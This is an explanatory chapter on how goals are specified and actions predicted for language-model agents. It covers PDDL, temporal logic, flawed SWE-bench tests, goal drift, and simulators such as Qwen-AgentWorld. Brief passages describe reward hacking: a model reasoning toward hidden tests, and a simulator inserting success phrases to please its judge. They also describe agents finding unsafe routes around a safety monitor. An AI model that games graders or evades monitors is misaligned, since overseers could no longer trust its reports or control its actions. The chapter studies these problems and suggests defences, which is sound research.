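A planning expert usually writes such a condition, or a language model translates it from a request. Both can use only facts included in the domain's formal description. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected requests for video game tests from staff at their company. One request was "hide under a staircase", but that game's description covered only weapons, ammunition and health. A developer can fix that by adding a fact about staircases. A request to eliminate two opponents within ten seconds is harder to handle because it concerns timing as well as the outcome.

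### Conditions on the whole run

Linear temporal logic can express goals about what happens over time. *VerifyLLM* (Grigorev, Kovalev and Panov, 2025) uses it to help check plans for household robots. G means that something holds at every moment, F that it becomes true at some moment, and U that one thing holds until another becomes true. "C must never be on B" becomes G ¬on(c, b). This formula applies to a whole rollout, but a program can evaluate it step by step if it keeps a record of what has happened so far.

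The notation suits safety rules, such as requiring an agent to authenticate a user before it reads any data. Engineers trained in logic write the formulas, or a model translates them, and a formula can easily be looser than the request. For the instruction "Heat water, add tea, serve", Grigorev and colleagues give

F(heat water) ∧ F(add tea) ∧ F(serve).

This requires each event to happen but doesn't fix their order. A robot that served an empty cup, added tea and then heated the water would satisfy it. A formula that does fix the order is

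(¬add tea U heat water) ∧ (¬serve U add tea) ∧ F(serve).

The software that checks their formulas tests only syntax, so the loose formula passes. In their system a language model also reviews the order of the steps, so the looseness does less harm than it would if a program applied the formula without that review.

### Software tests

A software test suite can check any behaviour that a program can trigger and observe. Programmers often write these tests for purposes other than judging an agent. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, takes real bug reports from open-source Python projects and reuses the tests that came with the human fix. The model sees the report and the code but not the tests. For SWE-bench Verified, experienced engineers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500.

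That review missed many faulty tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one implementation. One suite imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix that used another name failed immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description did not ask for. For example, the human fix for one mathematics function resolved three separate bugs, and its tests checked all three, but the task description covered only one.

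The 59.4% applies to tasks chosen because a model kept failing them. Even if the other 362 tasks were all sound, about 82 of the 500, or 16%, would be faulty. An agent that used one of these suites as its goal test could discard a correct fix and keep changing the code until it happened to use the right name.

Tests can also be too weak. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified and rejected about one in five of the previously passing solutions from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stronger tests risk being tied to the behaviour of the human fix. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), the team inspected its additions before the main evaluation, found such tests in 53 of the 500 tasks, and revised or removed them.

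OpenAI had advised developers to switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It later estimated in an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too, and it withdrew the advice. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a corrected edition that revises 102 of the 731 public tasks, 75 of them because the tests required details, such as exact strings or orderings, that the task never specified.

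Before using a test suite, a developer can check for both faults by running it on several correct solutions written in different ways and on several that are nearly right. A suite built around a single reference solution may reject other correct solutions because it has not been run on any others.

### Database states and rubrics

Agents that book flights or process refunds mostly change records, so their goal test can compare the final database with the one that correct handling would have left. τ-bench tests agents this way as they serve customers of a simulated airline and a simulated shop. The task's writer can produce the expected database by carrying out the right actions once. But the comparison rejects any other acceptable outcome, such as a different flight that would have suited the customer equally well.

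A test of the final state also doesn't check how the agent reached it. An agent that pays a refund without checking who is asking can leave the same database as one that checked. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a task as a success only if the result is correct and the run obeyed the safety rules. In one τ-bench study it reviews, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes.

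The loosest form is a rubric, a list of criteria in plain words that a judge model applies. It can cover almost anything, including whether a report is clear, and anyone can write one. But the verdicts are only as reliable as the judge. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a common failure in which the judge is too strict and rejects work that already meets the goal.

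*Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, to judge whether formal planning problems matched the requests behind them. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In eight of the 11 mistakes, the model rejected a faithful translation. In one, it ruled that a crate could not be clear while resting on another crate, although "clear" only means that nothing is on top.

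Many goals need more than one form of test. For a travel agent, the budget and dates can be exact conditions, so a judge only has to assess the quality of the itinerary.

### Translating requests into formal goals

Few users will write PDDL themselves, so a model has to translate for them. In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to turn descriptions of planning problems into PDDL. A program could parse 96.1% of the results and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. They checked this with an algorithm they wrote to decide whether two PDDL files describe the same problem, even if the files use different names or leave out facts that follow from the others.

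Dantas's survey still calls specification the bottleneck for safe agents and cites 24.8% to 34.2% from that benchmark, but newer models do far better. Rosa's team tested three models on classical problems, which contain only facts that are true or false, and on problems that also involve quantities or time. The ranges below cover prompts with and without a worked example, after up to two rounds of repair.

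| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetarium problems, same meaning as the reference | 27–42% | 93–98% | 100% |
| AutoPlanBench problems, same meaning as the reference | 71–84% | 100% | 100% |
| Problems with quantities or time, passed every automatic check | 50–73% | 97–98% | 93–100% |
| Problems with quantities or time, exact match with the reference | 0–7% | 7–13% | 22–25% |

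The last row counts only exact matches, which is a very strict standard. On the Planetarium problems without a worked example, all of Opus 4.7's files had the same meaning as the reference, but only 77% matched it exactly. Its real accuracy on quantities and time could therefore be well above 25%, but nobody has measured it.

The automatic checks pass some wrong translations. They check that the file parses, that a planner solves it, that VAL accepts the plan and that a judge model approves. In the Planetarium run without an example, all 59 of GPT-5.5's files passed, but four described a different problem from the reference.

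Small models remain much weaker. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* tested four open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters on NL-PDDL-Bench, its own collection of problems in 13 domains. Without extra training, 70% to 85% of their files parsed, and a planner could solve only 10% to 38% of those. A typical file listed the package, the truck and the destination but left out the road between two places, so the truck could not move.

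These models had to write down the objects and the starting state as well as the goal. Software can often read the state directly from a game or a database, so the model only has to translate the goal. Balyo's team tested this easier task on six models from 2025 with 90 requests, more than half of them written by people who had never used PDDL. The models got 92% to 96% right. Half of the requests had no correct translation, and the most common error was writing a goal for one of them anyway. The six models did this 18 times in total and wrongly refused a request 9 times. An early version of the prompt led to many more invented goals. The team reduced these by listing reasons why a goal might be impossible to express and giving the model a set phrase for saying so.

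In all these studies the models received a correct description of the actions. Translating that as well is a separate and harder job.

### A valid plan for the wrong task

A mistake in the goal doesn't make planning fail. It produces a good plan for something else. Suppose a model translates "A on B and B on C" but reverses the order of the blocks in each fact, or forgets one half. From the usual starting position, with C on A, a planner returns these plans:

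| Goal as written | Shortest valid plan | Final tower, top to bottom |
|---|---|---|
| A on B, B on C | C to the table, B onto C, A onto B | A, B, C |
| B on A, C on B | C to the table, B onto A, C onto B | C, B, A |
| B on C | B onto C | B, C, A |

VAL accepts all three plans because it checks each one against the goal as written. The second plan builds the tower upside down, but has the same length and first step as the correct plan. The third is only the tempting first move that ruins the original task.

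Rosa's team found a subtler case. A request told a planetary rover to collect a soil sample, send back the data and recharge as few times as possible. The translation included the sample and the data but left out the instruction about recharging. A planner solved it and the judge model approved it, although nothing in the file discouraged needless recharging.

The easiest protection is to test the goal test itself. For the blocks, a developer can write down the intended tower, which should pass, and the state after B goes onto C, which should fail. These two examples expose both mistakes before any planning begins, because the reversed goal rejects the intended tower and the half-finished goal accepts the incomplete one. For a preference such as fewer recharges, the developer has to check that the test ranks two complete runs correctly.

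### Goal drift

An agent can receive the right goal and still stop pursuing it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied this "goal drift" in a simulated investment fund, and Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. The system prompt tells the agent to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urge it to care about emissions instead. Menon's team measured drift in each period as

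drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *M*) / *T*,

where *A* is the money in stocks that fit the goal, *M* is the money in stocks that conflict with it, and *T* is the total budget. Drift is 0 when all the money serves the goal and 1 when all of it works against the goal.

GPT-4o-mini drifted, but every newer model showed zero or almost zero drift over 30 steps. When the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly carried on in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. A stronger model could inherit drift in this way when it finishes a job that a cheap model began. Handing over the current state and the goal test, without the transcript, should reduce the problem, though Menon's team did not try this.

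In another version, the agent had to reduce emissions until they passed a threshold and then switch to profit. After a long run by GPT-4o-mini, most of the models that took over recognized that the goal had changed and invested new money to suit it, but they kept the old environmental stocks. Arike's team had scored this kind of drift through inaction separately. A check on each new purchase would miss it, but the drift formula detects it because it covers the whole portfolio, as a goal test should.

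Some of the apparent drift came from a vague goal. GPT-5-mini returned to the goal reliably only when the prompt stated that the whole budget, including stocks already held, had to be used for that goal. The results also depend on the setting, since nearly all the models recovered fully in a simulated emergency room where they only had to put patients in order. All the models in the study are now at least a year old.

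In long coding sessions, an agent can lose part of the goal during compaction, when the harness replaces an overlong transcript with a summary that the model writes. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 real sessions in which users had stated 269 constraints before compaction. The summaries kept 81% of them. They dropped instructions about how to work, or what not to do, about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can often recover a lost description from the files it has already written, but it can't learn from those files that the user told it not to touch the production database. A harness that stores such rules separately can put them back after every compaction.

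There is little direct evidence that storing a plan outside the language model helps an agent follow it. Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, built a game-playing agent whose plan was stored in ordinary code. With the plan store switched off, the rate at which the agent abandoned the plan rose from 0 to 1. But the measurement compared the agent's actions with a plan the agent could no longer see, so a large rise was almost inevitable. The result also comes from one game, and only two runs without the store produced a usable score. No version of the agent completed a level in any of the 52 runs.

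### Training that rewards pleasing the grader

During the reinforcement learning that produces a reasoning model, a grader scores each attempt. The grader is a goal test, so it can have any of the faults described above. A model that tries to satisfy the grader can behave differently from one that tries to do the task, but only where the grader is wrong.

In a possible example from the SWE-bench audit, the tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from a later version of the software and decided to add it, writing in its chain of thought, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." This one remark can't show how often models reason this way.

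Training on more kinds of task does not necessarily solve the problem. If 1,000 practice attempts are split equally among 100 kinds of task, a trick that fools the grader for only one kind can help in at most 10 attempts, while learning to work out what each grader rewards can help in all 1,000. But doing what the user asked also works across tasks, so whether training favors that or satisfying the grader depends heavily on how often the graders are wrong.

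Someone who builds an agent on a finished model can't change the model's training, but can hide some of the goal tests from the agent. The agent uses the visible tests while it works, and the harness runs the hidden ones before accepting the result. A solution that passes the visible tests but fails hidden tests of the same requirement probably fits the visible tests better than it fits the task. If the hidden tests check anything the request doesn't state, they will reject correct work, as the SWE-bench tests did.

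## Predict the result of an action with a language model

A goal test checks states that already exist. To reject an action before taking it, an agent must predict the state that would follow. For the blocks, a one-line formula is enough. Nobody has such a formula for an online shop or a half-configured mail server, but a language model trained on a great deal of text about both can describe the predicted state in words.

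*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls a language model that predicts the result of an action a text world model. The same model can also act as the agent, with a separate prompt for each role.

A model can predict the result of an action by writing out either the full next state or only the changes. If the action moves C from A to the table, the full next state has all three blocks on the table and clear. The changes are that C is now on the table, A is now clear, and C is no longer on A. These are the add and delete lists from the blocks formula. A program can apply them to the old state, which gives the model fewer chances to alter a fact that the action didn't affect.

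### How much the model already knows

Language models did poorly in early tests of predicting an action's result. *Web Agents with World Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) used 100 tasks on simulated websites to test four leading models. Each model was given a web page and an action, and had to choose which of two pages would come next. The wrong page came from the same session and contained similar text. On average, the models chose correctly 54.75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Chae's team concluded that the models had no world model.

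*From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tested whether newer models could predict the exact text that a simulated environment would return. In a text game about simple science experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time with no examples and 73% with three. GPT-5 improved from 13% to 49%. Three examples can't teach a model how water boils, but they show it how the game phrases its replies, so much of the models' apparent ignorance was probably unfamiliarity with the format.

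There is also a theoretical reason to expect a capable agent to know what its actions do. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent which succeeds at enough long goals must have learned how its environment works. Their agent can receive any goal built from up to *n* subgoals in order, including a choice between two such sequences. On every one of these goals, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem also assumes that:

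- the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules;
- the agent can get from any state to any other;
- the agent sees the whole state and acts without randomness.

Let *P* be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Someone who can only watch the agent's choices can then calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies, for *n* > 1,

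|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof offers the agent either-or goals. Suppose a sticky door opens on some unknown fraction of pushes. The agent can aim for the door to open at most 20 times in 50 pushes, or more than 20 times, and its first action commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent picks the more likely one. Raising or lowering the threshold until the agent's choice switches shows roughly how often the door opens.

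If the door opens half the time and the agent is as good as possible at goals with 51 subgoals, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true probability. An agent with half the best possible success rate gives the same guarantee if it can handle 101 subgoals. The guarantee is less useful for rare events. For a result that happens 1% of the time, the first agent's estimate is only guaranteed to be within 0.02, twice the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about that result. It could therefore fail to learn about a rare but disastrous side effect.

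The theorem means that the behaviour of any trained agent that is general and long-horizon must encode a model of its environment. It does not show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that a prompt will elicit it. The theorem doesn't apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities. It also does not show that any particular language model is competent enough for the theorem to apply. In a small experiment with 20 states and five actions, however, the method recovered the rules with a low average error even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

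The theorem assumes that the agent sees everything, but an agent using a website can't see the site's stock levels or database. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random.

Probing is the other way to look for an implicit world model. A researcher trains a small model to read the state, such as the positions of pieces in a board game, from a network's internal activations, then alters those activations and checks whether the network acts as though the state had changed. Richens and colleagues cite several successes of this kind, and evidence from Bush and colleagues (2025) of planning inside agents built without an explicit world model.

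Probes usually find a representation of the current state rather than a prediction of the next one, and a probe trained on labelled examples may have learned from them some of what it appears to find in the model. However, probing can detect knowledge in an agent that plans too badly for the theorem to apply. The theorem and the probing results both make implicit world models plausible, but a builder still has to test whether the model can write useful predictions on request.

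### One decision on a web page

Accurate predictions would help a model choose actions. Chae's team also asked models to pick the right action from ten. GPT-4o chose correctly 53% of the time when it saw only the current web page, and 73% when it also saw the true result of each action.

Gu and colleagues' web agent, WebDreamer, uses simulated results of actions instead of the true ones. In their illustration, the agent is looking for a disk in an online shop. It proposes three actions: click "Office Products", click "Electronics", or type "Disk" into a text box. For each action, GPT-4o describes what would change, suggests a sensible next action, and describes the result of that action.

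GPT-4o then judges each imagined sequence as complete (1), on track (0.5) or incorrect (0). The agent averages these scores over several simulations, since any one may be wrong. "Electronics" gets 0.8, which is the average if, say, three simulations out of five complete the task and two are on track. The agent clicks "Electronics", looks at the real web page that appears, and starts again. With one step of simulation, the procedure is:

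```
function choose_action(page, goal):
    actions = drop_irrelevant(propose(page, goal))
    for action in actions:
        repeat several times:
            change  = ask_model("What would change on this page?", page, action)
            verdict = ask_model("Complete, on track or incorrect?", goal, change)
            record 1, 0.5 or 0 for this action
    return the action with the highest average
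```

Having GPT-4o simulate actions before scoring them raised its success rate from 17.6% to 23.6% on 233 tasks on simulated sites, from 26% to 37% on 100 tasks on live websites, and from 20.2% to 25.0% on another 104 live tasks. The samples are small and the model is old, but the success rate rose in all three tests. The gain was much smaller when GPT-4o scored the actions without simulating them first, so the prediction itself accounted for part of the improvement.

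Simulating two or three steps ahead helped less than simulating one. The model tended to simulate convenient next actions, even if the web page it had just predicted had no button for them. All the options then looked promising, and the scores no longer distinguished them.

### Training on recorded transitions

A weak simulator may not help at all. When a general model with 7 billion parameters replaced GPT-4o as the simulator, the agent solved 17.2% of the tasks on simulated sites, about the same as with no simulation. Gu's team then trained that small model on 3.1 million web interactions. A program collected the interactions by clicking and typing on web pages, and a larger model described how the screenshot changed after each action. With the trained simulator, the agent solved 21.9% of the tasks.

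Most agents already produce this kind of data, because each entry in an agent's log contains a state, an action and the state that followed. Chae's team collected 14,000 such transitions from simulated websites and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter simulator for an agent called WMA. A program compared the web pages before and after each action and listed the elements that appeared, disappeared or changed. A language model then turned each list into a short description, which the simulator learned to predict.

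The alternative was to predict the whole next web page, which averages about 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Most of it is the same as before, so a model that learns to reproduce it mainly learns to copy. The team compared the options on 200 tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent:

| Prediction the agent receives | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| Change, from a prompted general model | 17.5% |
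| Whole next page, from a trained model | 14.5% |
| Change, from a trained model | 22.0% |

Predicting the whole page worked less well than making no prediction. The best version solved only eight more tasks than using no prediction, which could be due to chance, but on the full set of 812 tasks the same method raised GPT-4o's success rate from 12.8% to 16.6%.

Predicting the whole state makes sense when the state is short, as in a text game, or when the simulator must run for many steps. Li's survey notes that short descriptions of changes lose their value fastest as simulations get longer, presumably because each new prediction builds on an incomplete description of the state. DynaWeb avoids this problem by predicting the change and then applying it to the old web page to get the new one, much as the blocks formula does.

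Chae's team also examined 50 wrong predictions. In 42% of them, the simulator made up something that could not be there, such as a product the shop didn't sell. Another 26% reflected a poor understanding of how websites work. In one, the simulator predicted that a search would succeed although the agent had not cleared the old text from the search box. A further 24% were true but too vague to help choose an action. A developer can look for these faults by comparing a few dozen predictions with the real results.

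In simpler environments, training can make prediction almost perfect. Li and Wang's experiments in *From Word to World* trained small models on 40,000 recorded runs for each of three text games, 70,000 for a simulated shop and 160,000 single exchanges with software tools. The table gives the share of predictions that matched the real response exactly:

| | Household tasks | Science experiments | Text adventures | Online shop | Software tools |
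|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 65% | 57% | 18% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77% | 73% | 49% | 57% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.9% | 98.6% | 70.6% | 79.1% | 48.9% |

In the tests behind the 99% figures, the simulator received a full description of the starting state for the household and science games, including things the agent could not see. It needed this information because it could not predict what opening a closed drawer would reveal without knowing what was inside.

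The amount of data needed also differs. Accuracy in the three games levelled off after about 20,000 runs. Accuracy in the shop kept improving up to about 70,000, and accuracy on the software tools was still rising at 160,000 examples.

### Whether simulated plans work in reality

Errors compound over a rollout, so accuracy on single steps does not settle whether a whole plan will work. To test this, Li and colleagues let agents attempt tasks inside the trained simulator, then replayed the same actions in the original environment. They define the consistency ratio as

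success rate of the replayed plans ÷ success rate of the same agent acting directly in the original environment.

Averaged over seven agents, the ratio was 0.96 for household tasks, 0.91 for science experiments, 0.92 for text adventures and 0.67 for the shop. A few individual results show how to read it:

| Agent and task | Acting directly | In the simulator | Replayed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
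| GPT-4.1, household | 67.2% | 68.6% | 69.6% | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o-mini, household | 7.7% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, text adventures | 97.4% | 100% | 69.4% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, shop | 29.4% | 17.4% | 16.5% | 0.56 |

The ratio can exceed 1, because an agent may happen to do better in the simulator. An agent that nearly always fails can also have a ratio of 1. The third row should worry a builder most, because every plan succeeded in the simulator but almost a third failed in reality. A check that relied on the simulator would have approved all the plans that failed.

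In the shop, by contrast, GPT-4o's success rate had already dropped inside the simulator, because the simulator had to invent search results and could not predict what the shop stocked. When the team started the simulation from real search results, GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. An agent that can safely look something up should do so and simulate only the steps that follow.

Text adventures had a ratio of 0.92 even though only 70.6% of single predictions matched exactly, so many of the mismatches must have been harmless differences in wording. *Beyond State Consistency* (2026) argues more generally that a world model has to preserve the consequences that matter for the next action, and that matching the text does not measure this.

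How well a simulator works also depends on which agents' runs it was trained on. When a simulator for the science game was trained only on GPT-4o's runs, GPT-4o-mini's ratio was 0.49, presumably because the weaker agent tried things that GPT-4o rarely did. Training on the same amount of data from four agents raised that ratio to 0.81, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 0.87 to 0.75, even though the mixture included its own runs. It is probably safest to train the simulator on runs from the agent that will use it, including failed runs.

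An agent can use such a model just to check an action it can't undo. In the simulated shop, buying ends the task, so Li's team had agents simulate the purchase first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per task, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51% to 53.3%. Allowing 50 checks often gave worse results than allowing a few. With a limit of 50, GPT-4-turbo's success rate was 25.6%.

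When an action is easy to take and reverse, the agent can take it instead of predicting its result. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Editing World Model* that predicting the output of a search or a test run adds little when the real output is available. They trained a model to predict whether a proposed step will advance the task and, if not, to rewrite the step and the reasoning behind it. Across six benchmarks, this improved average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative, depending on the agent. However, none of the alternatives predicted tool outputs, so the result is stronger evidence for their method than for their argument against predicting those outputs.

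### Qwen-AgentWorld

These simulators each covered one kind of environment or a handful of simple ones. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), published in June, Alibaba's Qwen team describes a single model for seven: web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites, desktop computers, and tools that agents call through a common protocol. It represents screens as text. The team drew on more than 10 million recorded interactions and trained the model in three stages:

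1. Further pre-training on interactions and on professional texts, including law and medicine, taught it what environments return. The team mostly ignored exchanges in which a tool just echoed its input.
2. Fine-tuning on 7,094 selected examples taught it to reason before it predicts.
3. Reinforcement learning improved the predictions. A judge model scored each one on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and a program checked some of the answers.

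In the third stage, the model began inserting phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into its predictions, because they raised the judge's score. Flawed graders are a problem in any training, but especially here, because a simulator biased towards reporting success will make bad actions look successful. The team countered this with the programmed checks and a stricter rule for content that has one exact answer.

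To compare models, the team built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 steps that agents had taken in real environments. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the true response and scored it from 0 to 100 on the same five criteria. The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.71, up from 54.74 before the special training. The smaller model's score rose from 47.73 to 56.39. GPT-5.4, a general model with no such training, scored 58.25.

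The half-point lead over GPT-5.4 means little, especially because Qwen-AgentWorld was trained on the benchmark's own criteria. A strong general model can apparently simulate these environments about as well as a specialist, and the training is most useful for making a smaller model nearly as good. Search was by far the hardest domain, with a top score of 37.82, because simulating it requires information about what is on the web at that moment.

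The team also used the simulator to train other agents. After training with the plain version, an agent's score on a test with real tools fell from 32.4% to 31.5%. The score reached 36.1% when the team gave the simulator notes on the hidden state, such as the contents of a database, and instructed it to inject errors or withhold part of an answer.

For search, the simulator generated fictional worlds so that an agent could not answer from memory. Over the early part of training, practice in these worlds raised a small agent's score on real searches from 34.0 to 50.3, while practice with a live search engine raised it to 45.6.

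### Learning to predict improves the agent

A separate experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* used no simulator. The team trained a 35-billion-parameter model only to predict an environment's next response, one response at a time, without tools or tasks to complete. They then tested the same model as an agent.

| Benchmark | Kind of task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Command line | 33.3 | 39.6 |
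| SWE-bench Verified | Software bugs | 64.5 | 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Harder software tasks | 42.2 | 47.4 |
| WideSearch | Collecting facts from the web | 33.4 | 46.2 |
| BFCL v4 | Calling software functions | 62.3 | 71.3 |
| Claw-Eval | Everyday digital work | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench | Everyday digital work | 39.8 | 49.4 |

The last three involve kinds of environment that were absent from the prediction training.

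One task shows how this might work. The agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server rejected messages because it did not recognize the recipient. Before the training, the model predicted that new routing rules would solve the problem, tried one variation after another and ran out of time. Afterwards, it predicted that the server would check the recipient before any routing rules. It added the address to the list of known recipients, and the setup passed every test.

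While working on terminal tasks, the model got 78.3% of its explicit predictions right after the training, up from 69.9% before. The Qwen team takes this as direct evidence that better prediction caused the better results. The evidence is suggestive, but the team compared the trained model only with the same model before training, so any extra practice at careful reasoning over long inputs might have produced part of the gain.

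Other teams have found similar effects. Li and colleagues got better agents in the household and science games when they taught a model to predict states before teaching it to act. The Qwen team also cites Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), who had an agent learn to predict terminal output during its ordinary training and roughly doubled its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

For a builder who can train the model, prediction is therefore worth considering even if the finished agent will never call a separate simulator.

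### Check the predictions against a small learned model

A language model can interpret an unusual request, but it may wrongly predict that an action will open a door, and then plan as if the door were open. A small neural network trained on transitions from one environment makes fewer such mistakes there, but can't interpret the request. In *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models*, Song and Cai (2026) combine the two kinds of model in a planner called Hybrid-WM, which represents a task as linked subtasks, each with a status such as pending, completed or failed.

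At every step, the small network predicts the new statuses for each available action and estimates how risky and how promising the action is. The language model receives the most promising and the riskiest actions with their predicted results. It chooses one and writes its own prediction. A program then compares the two predictions:

agreement = subtasks that both expect to change ÷ subtasks that at least one expects to change.

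If the language model predicts that subtasks 1 and 2 will change and the network predicts 2 and 3, the agreement is 1/3. When agreement is low, the language model must revise its prediction or reconsider the action. When agreement is moderate, the program raises its estimate of the action's risk.

Hybrid-WM completed 83.8% of tasks, compared with 66.8% for an agent that replanned without the network and 76.6% for the best rival hybrid. But to save money, Song and Cai ran the large-scale tests with a program that imitated GPT-4o-mini instead of the model itself. The program reproduced the model's choices, its false predictions and its success at correcting them, at rates calibrated on real runs. The benefit of correction was therefore partly built into the experiment, and a current model might make too few false predictions for the network to add much.

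Another flaw in the agreement formula is that it counts which subtasks change but ignores what they change to. If the language model predicts that a repair will succeed and the network predicts that it will fail, both predict a change of status, so the formula gives perfect agreement. The separate risk estimate may still catch the problem, but a builder who copies the design should compare the predicted statuses directly.

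## Write the world model as a program

A language model that predicts each result separately can make a new mistake at every step of a rollout. Instead, it can write the rules once, in PDDL or an ordinary programming language such as Python, and the resulting program can compute every transition. The program may still be wrong, but it is wrong in the same way every time, so a person can find the faulty line and fix it. It also runs thousands of times faster than a language model, so a planner can try many more actions.

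### The "move" action

One PDDL action is enough for the three blocks:

```
(:action move
  :parameters (?x ?from ?to)
  :precondition (and (on ?x ?from) (clear ?x) (clear ?to)
                     (not (= ?x ?to)) (not (= ?from ?to)))
  :effect (and (on ?x ?to)
               (not (on ?x ?from))
               (clear ?from)
               (when (not (= ?to table)) (not (clear ?to)))))
```

`?x` is the block to move, `?from` is whatever it rests on now, and `?to` is its destination. The table counts as an object that is always clear. The last two preconditions stop the planner from moving a block onto itself or to where it already is. The last effect applies only when the destination is a block, because the table still has room after a block lands on it.

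A person ordering a move would mention only the destination, but PDDL actions often include the origin too because that makes it easy to remove the old location from the list of facts (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026, *PDDLCoder*).

A classical planner receives the action, the starting facts and the goal. It fills in the names in every possible way and keeps the versions whose preconditions hold. From the usual starting position, with C on A, there are three. The planner applies the effects of each one, tests the goal, and repeats the process from the new states. One move leads to three new arrangements, two moves lead to five more, and three moves lead to the last four of the 13. One of those four meets the goal, so the planner returns the moves that led to it:

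| Action | Facts it requires | Facts it removes | Facts it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| move C from A to the table | C on A, C clear, table clear | C on A | C on the table, A clear |
| move B from the table to C | B on the table, B clear, C clear | B on the table, C clear | B on C |
| move A from the table to B | A on the table, A clear, B clear | A on the table, B clear | A on B |

On larger problems, planners such as Fast Downward use heuristics to decide which states to examine first.

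### Draft, replay, repair

Suppose a language model drafts this action but omits the exception for the table, so its last effect is just `(not (clear ?to))`. Moving a block to the table then marks the table as full, and nothing else can go there until some block leaves. A developer can look for such mistakes by replaying recorded experience through the program. Each record contains a state, an action, and either the state that followed or a note that the action was refused.

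```
function build_world_model(description, records, limit):
    program = ask_model("Write these rules as a program.", description)
    repeat up to limit times:
        mismatch = replay(program, records)
        if mismatch is none: return program
        program = ask_model("Repair this program.", program, mismatch)
    return failure

function replay(program, records):
    for state, action, observed in records:
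        predicted = program(state, action)   # "refused" if a precondition fails
        if predicted != observed:
            return state, action, predicted, observed
    return none
```

If the records describe only the blocks, replaying the three-step solution does not expose the mistake, because only one step puts a block on the table. A record of someone taking apart the finished tower exposes it. After A moves to the table, the draft predicts that B cannot move there too, but the record shows B on the table. Given both the prediction and the observation, the language model can add the missing exception. Once the program matches every record, the planner can start using it.

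The records must include refused actions. If they contain only moves that worked, a draft with no preconditions will pass, because its effects are correct whenever the move is legal. A planner using that draft would then try to move A out from under C.

### From household robots to card games

LLM+P, a 2023 system, used a language model to translate planning problems into PDDL, but according to Laule and colleagues it needed a ready-made description of the actions. In the same year, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4 write the action descriptions too, in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*. GPT-4 described one action at a time and kept a list of the kinds of fact it had invented. It then revisited all the actions with the full list, because a kind of fact invented for a later action might matter to an earlier one.

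GPT-4 wrote 41 actions for three domains in this way. Experts found 59 errors in them, only three of which were in syntax. The action for picking up an object, for example, didn't account for something else being stacked on top. GPT-4 corrected every error once someone explained it in plain English. With the corrected actions, Fast Downward solved 95% of the household tasks and all of the delivery tasks. When GPT-4 wrote the plans itself, it solved 15% of the household tasks and none of the delivery tasks.

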